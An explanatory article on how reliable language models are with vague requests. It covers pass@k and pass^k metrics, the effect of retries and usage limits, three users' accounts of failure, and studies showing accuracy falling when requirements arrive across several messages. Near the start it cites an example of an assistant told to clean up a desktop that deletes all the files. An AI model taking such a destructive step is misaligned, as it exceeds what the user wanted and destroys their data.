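# How reliable language models are on vague requests, and what retries and usage limits change

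## What a vague request is, and how reliability is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a text continues. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude let people use a chat window to ask such a model for answers, documents and computer code in ordinary language. These requests are often only a sentence or two long, which is rarely enough to say everything the person wants. A colleague would know the missing details or ask about them. A model may still produce the intended result without them. If it doesn't, whether trying again helps depends on what went wrong the first time.

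An underspecified request fits several results, of which the user wants only some. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up the desktop, and the assistant deletes all the files. Deleting the files and sorting them into folders both fit the request, but the user presumably wanted them sorted.

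Programming requests can be vague in less obvious ways. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, discuss a practice task to write a function that finds the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and pieces of text. The maximum could be the largest whole number, the largest number of either kind or, at a stretch, the text that comes last in alphabetical order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function for the largest number of either kind, but the task's tests accepted only the largest whole number.

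This is a misreading, in which the model works from an interpretation of the request that the user did not intend. A rough way to tell a misreading from an ordinary mistake is to ask whether the same output would have been right for someone else who typed the same words. The function for the largest number clearly would have been. Richter and Papadakis formally define a description as underspecified if it admits several feasible programs, including the intended one. Programming skill alone cannot solve this problem, because nothing in the words singles out the right program. The model can identify it only through context, convention or a question to the user.

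### What "it did not understand me" can mean

Users say this about at least four different events, and only some of them involve a vague request.

Vague requests often leave out a detail. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London and gives the dates, neighbourhood and departure airport, but not the budget or whether a stopover is acceptable. People leave things out like this all the time. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, use the sentence "Don't spend too much", which leaves out what the listener should save. The speaker doesn't need to include it because the situation normally makes it obvious.

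Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, measure missing information as the number of further facts that would settle the answer in every case. If an animal is known only to swim and could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, the number is three: whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. Sometimes one fact is enough, since having gills already identifies the shark. A model can also guess correctly without the missing facts. Huang and colleagues note that on MediQ, a test of medical dialogue, a mid-sized model picks the right answer in roughly 60–70% of cases from the incomplete opening information alone. A correct answer therefore does not show that the request was complete or that the model noticed any gap.

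An ambiguous phrase is a different problem, because the words have two meanings. In "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope", an example from Wildenburg and colleagues, the telescope could be in Andrei's hand or in the bag. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) adds another category to its classification of vague questions, for expressions that have one general meaning but depend on a point of view. The paper's title is a good example of a vague question, because it does not identify the championship and "richest" might refer to revenue or to the owner's fortune.

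Researchers disagree about what "underspecified" means. Huang and colleagues use it only for missing information and treat ambiguity separately, while Wildenburg and colleagues count every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, since further information would settle its meaning too. The wider definition suits a user's problem better, because in both cases the model may work on the wrong reading and one more sentence from the user could have prevented it. Richter and Papadakis also include contradictory requests, where the model has to give up one requirement to meet another and the user has not said which to give up.

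Then there are users who change their goal midway. Someone asks for a report for engineers, sees the draft, and decides that it should go to customers. The first request was perfectly clear when the user sent it. OpenAI's rule is that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person, but that the model should lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant when it cannot tell a follow-up from a change of subject. That is a sensible default, and it also means that bits of the old goal can survive into the new draft. Long conversations add a complication: when one outgrows what the model can process, ChatGPT drops part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which part has gone. A requirement that the user stated plainly an hour ago may no longer be there. (These are the rules of October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release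 Notes* (2026) record an update in August 2026, mainly on teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do.)

Finally, a model can carry out a request badly even when nothing about it needs clarifying. OpenAI lists such execution errors separately from misunderstandings of the task, and gives a wrong medication dosage as an example.

Users have trouble telling these apart because all of them end in a bad result, though the model's reply sometimes gives a clue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of systems that search for material and write long answers, sorts their replies to vague queries into three groups: the system asks a clarifying question about missing or ambiguous information before it goes on, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed anything. The third kind is the worst for users, because they have to discover the misreading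 from the finished work. OpenAI wants its models to make a safe guess where they can, state assumptions and ask questions where appropriate, and avoid trivial questions. In the recommended reply to the London example, the model lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 ceiling, and asks for corrections before it books anything.

### Why the same request gets different answers

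Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text. The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. If one token has an 80% chance at temperature 1 and the only other possible token has 20%, the odds are four to one. At temperature 0.5 the odds become sixteen to one, or about 94% against 6%. At temperature 2 they shrink to two to one. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token.

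Even at temperature 0, a model does not always give the same answer to the same request. Computers round the numbers in the model's calculations, and the rounding can change with the hardware and with how a server groups requests for processing. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

One swapped token matters most when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in steps with tools such as a file editor or a command line. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software issues, with ten runs of every issue in each configuration. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with a remark about searching for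 the relevant code and the other with a remark about checking the source. The first run then searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Both runs interpreted the task correctly, so the first failed because of bad execution rather than a misreading, and a second attempt would have fixed it.

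An agent's performance also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model context and tools and runs its steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. In the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the issues in one harness and 34.9% in another, at the same temperature. Servers may also affect results. In a separate engineering post, Anthropic reports anecdotally that success rates seem to drift with the time of day, probably because of traffic.

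### Counting successes over several attempts

Because a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, researchers repeat each task and report two figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. The standard way of estimating pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether a model could find a working program at all. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which need to succeed with every customer.

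Take one task on which each attempt succeeds with chance p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

Both measures equal p for a single attempt, but the gap between them grows with more attempts. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets three in a row right only about 42% of the time. The same agent gets at least one of three right about 98% of the time, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either number.

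With more than one task, the average starts to hide things. Here are two pairs of tasks with the same average score:

| | First task | Second task | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks succeed half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| One always succeeds, one always fails | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average alone can't distinguish these pairs. Retrying helps only when failure is a matter of chance, as in the top row. In the bottom row, whatever made the task fail will still be there on the next attempt. This is also why Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, insist on calculating both figures for each task before averaging. Putting the overall 50% into the formula would give 87.5% for the bottom row, which is wrong.

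Real agents fall between the two rows. One coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. So the agent nearly always solved some tasks, almost never solved a larger number, and solved or failed the rest by chance.

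*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) provides a newer example, testing agents on analytical work in several stages. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54.2% on pass@3 and 31.2% on pass^3, meaning it solved 26 tasks at least once and 15 every time. On the 11 tasks it solved only some of the time, success depended on chance. On a second group of 18 tasks, it never succeeded. Three failures on a single task are weak evidence that the model can't do it, since a task with a 20% chance of success fails three times running about half the time, but 54 failures without one success are hard to attribute to luck. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the two figures were equal on one group of tasks, so it solved each task there either all three times or never.

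Because p isn't known in advance, testers run a task n times, count c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). If C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, the estimates are 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) for pass@k and C(c, k) / C(n, k) for pass^k. With five successes in ten runs, 10 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 8.3%. Cubing the observed 50% success rate instead gives 12.5%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. Some tests still use it, including *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks. The error is smaller there because each task is run 20 times. For a task that succeeds in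 half of those runs, the shortcut gives 12.5% and counting groups gives 10.5%.

Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the right attempt, which matters when applying these scores to vague requests. Chen and colleagues had automatic tests for that. One of their models solved 37.7% of problems with a single attempt, and for 77.5% of problems at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests. When the researchers instead picked the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%. The model is long obsolete, but most of the benefit of many attempts came from the checking, and a user who cannot tell a right result from a plausible one will not get that benefit.

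Testers also remove vagueness on purpose, so published success rates mostly describe clear requests, and a user with a vague one should probably expect a lower rate. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their simulated customers until only one outcome was possible. Their agent still has to ask for details, but the customer always has a definite answer. Anthropic gives similar advice and describes a flawed task that asked for a script without giving a file path, although the tests looked for the script in one particular place. An agent could follow those instructions and still fail. According to Anthropic, when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken. That advice is for test designers, but a user who sees a capable model repeatedly fail at an ordinary task should also suspect the request.

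### Ways of trying again

A plain retry sends the same request again. The formulas describe plain retries as long as the attempts are independent. Attempts within one conversation are not, because the failed answer stays in the text the model uses to generate its next answer. Starting a new conversation removes that dependence, but any misleading wording in the request remains. Richter and Papadakis found that coding models often settle on one wrong reading and repeat it every time, which they call detrimental semantic collapse.

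A restated retry starts a new conversation with all known requirements gathered into one message. This changes the chance of success, so earlier failures are little help in predicting the next attempt. The new conversation also omits any goal the user has abandoned, so a restated retry is a natural choice after a change of mind. Either kind of retry can use many tokens when an agent is working on a long task, so Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting the number of retries and tokens alongside the success rate.

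Programs also resend requests automatically when a server doesn't answer, perhaps because it is overloaded. Such a failure doesn't show that the model misunderstood the request, because the model produced no answer. Test results can still combine the two kinds of failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts server errors as failed attempts, along with the agent's own mistakes.

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a user or program may send in a short period. A usage allowance is the amount of model use a subscription includes in a set period, such as five hours or a week. A user who keeps retrying a vague request uses up this allowance on the same unsolved problem.

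## Three users' accounts of failure and persistence

Many people have described persisting with a language model after a bad start, and they disagree about whether it was worth it, partly because they faced different obstacles. One programmer spent four sessions on a language that the models handled badly. A writer with a tax spreadsheet barely got to use the model. A blogger making slides for Instagram couldn't make clear what he wanted.

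### Compiler errors in an unfamiliar language

The programmer posted *A Direct Challenge*, an open letter to four AI companies, on Google's forum for AI developers. It is signed "A User Who Has Seen Behind the Curtain". The letter is undated but mentions GPT-5, so it comes from August 2025 or later. The programmer wanted to learn how Koka, a research programming language, connects to C code, and expected this to take 30 minutes. Three sessions failed completely and cost hundreds of dollars. The fourth took several hours and produced a solution, which the programmer calls a "success", in quotation marks. The letter lists seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but doesn't identify which model made which errors.

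In one stretch of the fourth session, a model wrote a line that broke Koka's grammar. The programmer rewrote it, but the compiler then could not find the function because a keyword was missing. Adding the keyword exposed a type mismatch. The model proposed a more complicated pattern, and the types were still wrong. The programmer worked out that the C file needed importing, which led to an error in the C code. The model's next attempt passed the wrong kind of value to a function, and the solution was to read the value directly. The programmer made three of the corrections, and both of the model's later suggestions failed.

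This failure wasn't a misreading, since anyone who typed the same request would have wanted code that compiles. Although the compiler checks every attempt for free, which seems to favor retrying, that check is only useful if some attempt eventually passes. Here the programmer had to supply much of the answer.

Over thousands of earlier exchanges, the programmer had also developed ways of managing the conversation:

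- having the model write notes on the documentation, then removing the documentation to save tokens
- fixing the order of topics with a table of contents, so that the model would not jump ahead
- deleting false statements from the model's replies
- rewriting wrong replies so that the model appeared to have given the right answer in the first place

The last item on the list makes sense because a wrong reply otherwise stays in the conversation, and the programmer found that corrections alone did not stop the same errors from coming back. The table of contents is the only item that deals with a vague request. Someone who asks for help learning an interface hasn't told the model where to start or how much to cover.

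The programmer insists that the models did not lack knowledge, because they had Koka's source code and documentation in the conversation when they made the grammar errors. That counts against the idea that they only needed more information, but they may still have lacked knowledge, since a model has probably seen far less Koka than Python in training and a manual may not make up for that. Either way, more documents did not fix the problem, and persistence worked only because the programmer could diagnose each error.

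*Claude Code Rate Limits* (2026), a user's account of repeated lockouts from Anthropic's coding agent, shows how a long conversation becomes expensive. The user made nearly 500 requests in one conversation over several days. The model's answers made up only about 3% of the $67.58 bill, and the new prompts cost 15 cents. Nearly all the rest went on storing the conversation and rereading it. Someone who keeps correcting a model in the same conversation therefore pays for it to reread its failed attempts with every new request.

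### Two prompts on a free plan

*I almost ditched Claude over its brutal rate limits*, a short daily.dev summary of a writer's article, describes a problem with usage limits rather than the model's abilities. The writer reached the free plan's cap within two prompts and nearly gave up on Claude. The writer got around the cap by using Claude at off-peak hours, and Claude then correctly calculated income from a tax spreadsheet after other AI tools had failed. The summary is undated and doesn't say which Claude model the writer used.

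The later sessions differed from the first in the time of day, which could plausibly have helped. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that an Anthropic employee had confirmed that the five-hour allowance runs down faster between 5am and 11am Pacific time on weekdays, including on the free plan. Usage also depends on the prompt. Engadget's *Claude AI*, a guide to the free plan in 2026, explains that each question takes a different amount of computing, so a large spreadsheet could use far more of the allowance than a short question.

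This writer only had to wait to try again, but other users wait much longer. In *Hit quota after 2 prompts, just rebooted and started a new session* (2026), a paying subscriber on Google's forum describes asking Claude Sonnet to review a desktop program for a performance bug. The review went through, but the quota ran out when the user asked for the fix. Rewording the request would not have helped, because the next reset was more than 71 hours away and the user had also used up the quota for one of Google's own models.

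The tax result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose three equally good models each get a calculation right half the time, and a user tries each of them once. In 37.5% of such trials, exactly one model will succeed, and the user will prefer it even though it is no better than the others. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* suggests this is a real concern. Three staff members asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same seven questions, and repeating a question produced inconsistent answers. The chatbots also made assumptions about who the users were and what they wanted, so some of the variation may have come from gaps in the questions.

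Retrying with a hint did help in a test by The Finance Buff, a personal finance site. Its author gave four chatbots the same tax calculation, then told them he had heard that people who take the standard deduction could deduct some cash donations from 2026. He also asked ChatGPT to recheck how much Social Security income was taxable. All four revised their answers. ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got $1,640, which matched the author's own calculator, while Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.20 got $1,411.

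The author knew what to hint at because he already had the right answer, but most people who ask a chatbot about their taxes don't. Comparing chatbots is not a safe substitute for knowing the answer, since Gemini and Grok gave the same figure, which was $229 too low.

### Eight slides in one picture

Of the three accounts, the blogger's comes closest to describing a vague request. In *I Hit My Claude Limit on a Tuesday. Then I Met Gemini*, Ceylan describes turning to Google's Gemini Pro in 2025 after using up his Claude allowance. He wanted to turn an article he had written into an Instagram carousel, a post with several images that readers swipe through. Gemini wrote reasonable prompts for eight slides, but when he asked for the content of each one, it produced a single graphic that combined all eight ideas.

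That misreading was understandable, since some people would want a one-page summary. Ceylan asked Gemini to split the graphic into eight separate images and received another combined graphic. He explained in more detail and got a third. Gemini then suggested that he do the job himself in Canva or Figma, two design programs. He gave up, and advises readers in his position to wait for their Claude allowance to reset.

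Missing information explains the first graphic better than the later ones, because a request for eight separate images is fairly clear. Gemini may have kept reworking the earlier graphics, which were still in the conversation. The obvious remedy for that would be to start a new conversation. Or Gemini may have been able to make only one image per reply, in which case the obvious remedy would be to ask for one slide at a time. Ceylan's remark that Gemini works well one prompt at a time supports this second explanation. He only tried explaining the same request more fully in the same conversation, which would not have fixed a limit on the number of images. He is confident from past experience that Claude would have done the task in a single exchange, but he doesn't describe giving it to Claude.

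Amanda Caswell, an editor at a technology site, had more success with adding information, though she added it at the start rather than in response to a failure. In Tom's Guide's *I hit Claude’s new usage limits*, from the time of the Claude 4.6 models, she describes reaching the cap on her $20-a-month Pro plan in the middle of a project. She used to send five or six short messages to start developing an idea. Now she first writes down the goal, the constraints and the raw data, then sends everything in one message that also specifies what the finished work should look like. She reports better first drafts and 80% fewer messages.

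The 80% is the drop from five messages to one. It is a poor measure of how much of the allowance she saved, since a long message uses more of it than a short one. She has also always used several chatbots, and she says she rarely reaches the cap on any one because she divides her work among them, so the fuller messages may be only part of the reason. The advice is still sound for requests that leave out details, because a plain retry gives the model no new information.

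Ceylan reasonably objects to advice of this kind. He thinks a product has failed if people have to learn how to prompt it, because the whole attraction of AI is that a non-expert can use it. Writing out everything relevant also takes time, occasionally more than doing the job by hand. In his case, one clarifying question about whether he wanted one image or eight might have prevented the misreading without requiring any special skill from him.

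### Who writes these accounts, and when

These stories can't show how common the failures are. The programmer mentions thousands of exchanges but describes one topic in detail, and people are more likely to write a long open letter after a terrible week than after an ordinary one. Estimating a failure rate requires counting the uneventful sessions too, as studies of coding logs do when they measure how often developers push back. Complaints about Claude's peak-hour limits also couldn't show how many users were affected, and they had gone on for days before the Anthropic employee gave a figure. According to PiunikaWeb, about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before, and only around 2% of those on the largest plan would notice a real difference.

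Satisfied users have less reason to post, but one wrote a post titled *I'm the only one happy with the limits?* on the forum where the programmer's letter appeared. This user works on code in small, separate pieces, gives the model context, and names the libraries and frameworks it should use. The user sees running out of allowance as a sign of doing something wrong. These habits may well explain the good experience, but the user might also have easier projects, and we can't tell which from a forum post.

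People who gave up after one bad answer, or who never noticed that the model had misread them, also rarely post about it. For vague requests, the lack of accounts of unnoticed misreadings is probably the most serious gap. Ceylan could see at a glance that he had one picture instead of eight, and the programmer had a compiler to flag errors, but a wrong assumption in a tax calculation can go into a return unnoticed. Success stories have a similar bias, because a writer who came back at a quieter hour and got another wrong total would have had much less to report.

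Accounts also go out of date quickly. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, published in November 2026 by a company that makes data software, gave 22 older models the same exam as current ones. No model earned an A until July 2026, and four now pass all 43 items. The programmer's list of models ends well before then, so the letter is poor evidence of how a current model would handle Koka. A data analysis exam doesn't show that either, but it would be easy to repeat the programmer's task with current models and check the results with the compiler.

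As models improve, failures caused by missing information should last longer than failures caused by a lack of skill. A newer model might guess better or ask sooner, but it would still have to find out whether Ceylan wanted one picture or eight.

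## Requirements revealed one message at a time

Ceylan's slides don't show whether Gemini failed because of the task or because he explained it over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested the difference on a large scale in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that models usually solve when given the complete instruction at once, and had a simulated user reveal the same requirements one message at a time. Scores fell by an average of 39%.

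### Splitting a complete instruction

In one of their maths problems, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The question is how much profit he makes. On the usual reading, the house gains 150% of its purchase price, or $120,000, so it is now worth $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, which leaves a profit of $70,000. (Even this version is slightly vague. Someone who applied the 150% to the full $130,000 would get $195,000.)

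The split version gives the same facts in five messages:

1. The user's friend Josh has sold his home, and the user wants to know his profit.
2. Josh bought it for $80,000.
3. He spent $50,000 on repairs.
4. The value of the house went up by 150%.
5. That is all the user knows. What is the profit?

To make these pieces, the researchers had a language model split each instruction into segments, and they dropped any instruction with fewer than three. The model then reworded the segments so that each made sense by itself, and moved the overall aim to the front. To check that no information was lost, the researchers ran each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times as a list of the pieces, and ten times as a shuffled list. They kept it only if both lists scored at least 80% as well as the original. Finally, they read and edited every set of pieces by hand.

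GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the whole instruction but reveals at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fits best. If the tested model asks what Josh paid for the house, the simulated user can reply with the price. The tested model isn't warned that information is missing. A program grades each of the model's answers, and the conversation ends when one is correct or the pieces run out. Only the best answer counts, which favours the split conversations because a model given the complete instruction gets only one attempt.

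As controls, each model also received the original instruction in one message and, separately, all the pieces as a list in one message. The list used the same rewording as the conversation, so it would also have scored badly if the rewording had caused the lower scores. Its average score was 95.1% of the original's, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several messages. The list is also roughly what a user would send when retrying with the whole request restated.

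The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for software tools, captioning tables, solving school maths problems, and summarizing about 20 documents. They used 90 to 120 instructions per task and ran each one ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

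### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that the models had become worse at the tasks or only less consistent. The ten runs make it possible to tell. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the best run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or roughly the gap between a very good run and a very bad one:

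A = P90(scores)  and  U = P90(scores) − P10(scores).

They then average both figures over all instructions. When answers are either right or wrong, each run scores 100 or 0. If the model solves an instruction in every run, aptitude is 100 and unreliability is 0. If it solves the instruction in six runs out of ten, both figures are 100.

Laban and colleagues illustrate aptitude and unreliability with a model that succeeds in 60% of its runs on ten instructions. It might solve six instructions every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine of them in six or seven out of ten runs each and the tenth never, which makes both figures 90. Retrying would help only in the second case.

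The real models were closer to the second case. Splitting the instructions lowered average aptitude by about 15%, from 76.2 points to 64.5, and raised unreliability by 112%, from 23.5 points to 49.9. The models could still solve most of what they had solved before, but much less dependably. However, a model can lose most of its successes without losing any aptitude, because an instruction it solves in three runs out of ten gets the same aptitude as one it solves in all ten.

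Strong models lost about the same share of their scores as weak ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less on Python, falling from 78.0% to 65.6%, but its score on software commands fell from 95.4% to 33.3%. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3, did no better than the others.

Splitting complex instructions across just two messages made GPT-4o much less reliable. The researchers took 31 such instructions and presented each in one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. The researchers conclude that the number of messages matters little and that only giving everything at once helps. GPT-4o did seem to get less reliable with more messages, but the largest change was from one message to two. Splitting a simpler request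 in two might do less harm.

Translation was an exception. When the simulated user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they had the whole text. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, but Josh's entire profit has to be recalculated once the 150% is revealed. Revealing requirements gradually is therefore riskiest when a late one can change everything the model has already done.

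### How the conversations go wrong

In one failed conversation, the simulated user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Before learning what the pastries are, the model invents four kinds, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and starts counting. The user then says that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, each with a third of the calories of the normal size. Once the user gives the calories for the normal sizes, the model correctly calculates 40,000 for the rolls and, one reply later, 45,000 for the muffins. It gives 45,000 as its final answer instead of adding the two to get 85,000.

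Laban and colleagues name four causes of such failures:

- Models propose complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions.
- They rely too heavily on their previous answers, which grow longer with each revision. Even the correct Python functions were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions.
- They give too much weight to the first and last messages. After eight batches of documents, 20% of a summary's citations were to the last batch and only 8% each to the second and third.
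- They write long replies, which probably contain more assumptions. On five of the six tasks, conversations with longer replies scored lower.

These are patterns in the conversation logs, so they don't establish what caused what. A long reply might be a symptom of confusion.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its last one. They took finished conversations based on the same split instructions, replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, 50.9% of the failed conversations now succeeded, but 14.7% of the successful ones now failed. More conversations had originally succeeded than failed, so the gain across all tasks was only 2.7 points out of 100. Filler text of the same length as the original replies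 worked just as well, so the gain didn't come from shortening the conversation.

The benefit also depended on the task. Removing the replies raised scores on software commands by 22.3 points but lowered Python scores by 13.3 points, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping.

Li and colleagues then removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations in which splitting the instruction had lowered the score. In 63.7% of them, at least one of these removals improved the result, but a reply's position in the conversation was a poor guide to whether removing it would help. The programmer's idea of deleting false statements from models' replies was sound, but it required knowing which statements were false. A user who can't tell is probably better off starting again.

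### Reminders, recaps and new conversations

Laban and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. The average scores were:

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces as a list in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
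| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per message, then a final recap | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Repeating the earlier requirements in every message helped a little. Ending with a recap that listed every requirement again and marked the earlier answers as wrong recovered about half of the loss. The researchers consider this recap unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Still, a user who has just received a wrong result could easily write such a recap.

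Starting a new conversation looks better, however. GPT-4o scored 14 points higher, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points higher, when the list of requirements opened a conversation than when it came as a recap at the end of one. The requirements were the same, so the earlier conversation lowered the scores. This is the clearest evidence in the study for starting over with the requirements restated.

Other remedies did little. Telling GPT-4o at the start that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification raised its score from 59.1% to 60.2%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it had the original instruction, but in split conversations unreliability was still about 30 points with both the model and the simulated user at 0. One different word in an early reply can change the user's next message and everything after it.

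The researchers advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong. A plain retry may be enough, but they recommend gathering the requirements into one message first. To save effort, the user can ask the model to consolidate everything they have said so far, then paste the result into the new conversation.

They didn't test that last step, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to it in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. A model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, which the tested model then answered. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 73.9% and GPT-5.2's from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with 86.9% and about 91% with the original instructions. Ordinary summaries and a tool for remembering facts about the user barely helped GPT-4o-mini.

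The rewriting model had guidelines based on failed example conversations, which gave it an advantage over a user's quick request to consolidate, but it still recovered only about 60% of the loss. The rewritten requests may have left out or distorted some requirements, so a user should check such a summary before relying on it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models lack an accurate reading of the user's intent, not the ability to do the task. This is convincing, since the same models solve the same tasks from complete instructions. When information is missing, a model guesses what an average user would want. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models can't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. That doesn't fit their experiment, where the user has revealed everything by the last message and the rewriting model recovers much of it from that same conversation.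 Putting scattered requirements together is also an ability, and future models could get better at it.

### Newer models and changing requests

All 15 models in the original experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues gave the same split instructions to newer models and found that the problem persisted, though it was somewhat smaller. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o.

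Real users also change their minds, and *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulates this. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, then mention being vegan (a "reveal"), change the location to Brooklyn (a "revision"), and finally ask to book a table (a "switch"). The researchers start from a problem with a known answer and invent earlier messages that lead up to it, so that they can grade the final answer automatically. Their main test includes two changes of each type.

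GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on maths. On software repair it fell only from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks out of 50, which could be chance. The size of the drop in maths depended heavily on the type of change. Two reveals alone lowered GPT-5.5's score by 3 points, while two switches lowered it by 11.5. Adding a forgotten detail may therefore be fairly safe with a recent model, at least on easy problems. But when the model had to search for information, two reveals lowered GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%.

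Three models, including GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.20, scored zero on software repair once requests changed, though they scored between 56% and 84% on the complete versions. Most models could use their tools 100 times per user message, and agents such as GPT-5.1 reached that limit before finishing, so the zeros don't mean that the models misunderstood every request. These agents used their tools almost entirely to search and read files, and fewer than four uses in 100 were to run or edit code. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 76% either way, but the researchers had given it a limit of 200 because it often ran out.

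Tack and colleagues tested whether models lose track of the request by having GPT-5.1 state, after each message, what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time with two reveals and 82% with two switches. In a separate test on database queries, restating the full current request in every message raised GPT-5.5's score after switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it got everything at once. Losing track of what the user wants thus explains much of the drop in score, but the earlier conversation seems to interfere even when the current request is clear. Starting a new conversation makes more sense when the task changes than when the user only needs to add a forgotten detail.

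Adding requirements to a working program can break features that already worked. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-message coding conversations. In 40–73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later messages rarely restored it. A user who checks only the newest feature would miss these regressions.

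Splitting a question across several messages can make a model much less reliable even when its average score barely changes. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions that require combining several facts, and tested ten models, mostly with document search. One question asks when the *Real Housewives* series from the largest city in a certain state began, and identifies the state only as the one where the radio station WEKL broadcasts. With document search, scores fell by 11.7% on average and unreliability rose by 47%. Gemma-4-31B, a recent model, lost only 0.7 points, from 44.3 to 43.6, but its unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 points to 15.0, because its best runs improved while its worst runs deteriorated.

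Their results also suggest that restating everything has a limit, because a complete request may be clear to the model but still make a poor search query. A final recap recovered 92–123% of the loss with three search methods that first pick out names or keywords from the message, but only 7–39% with the other four, which search using the message text more directly.

### How realistic the simulated users are

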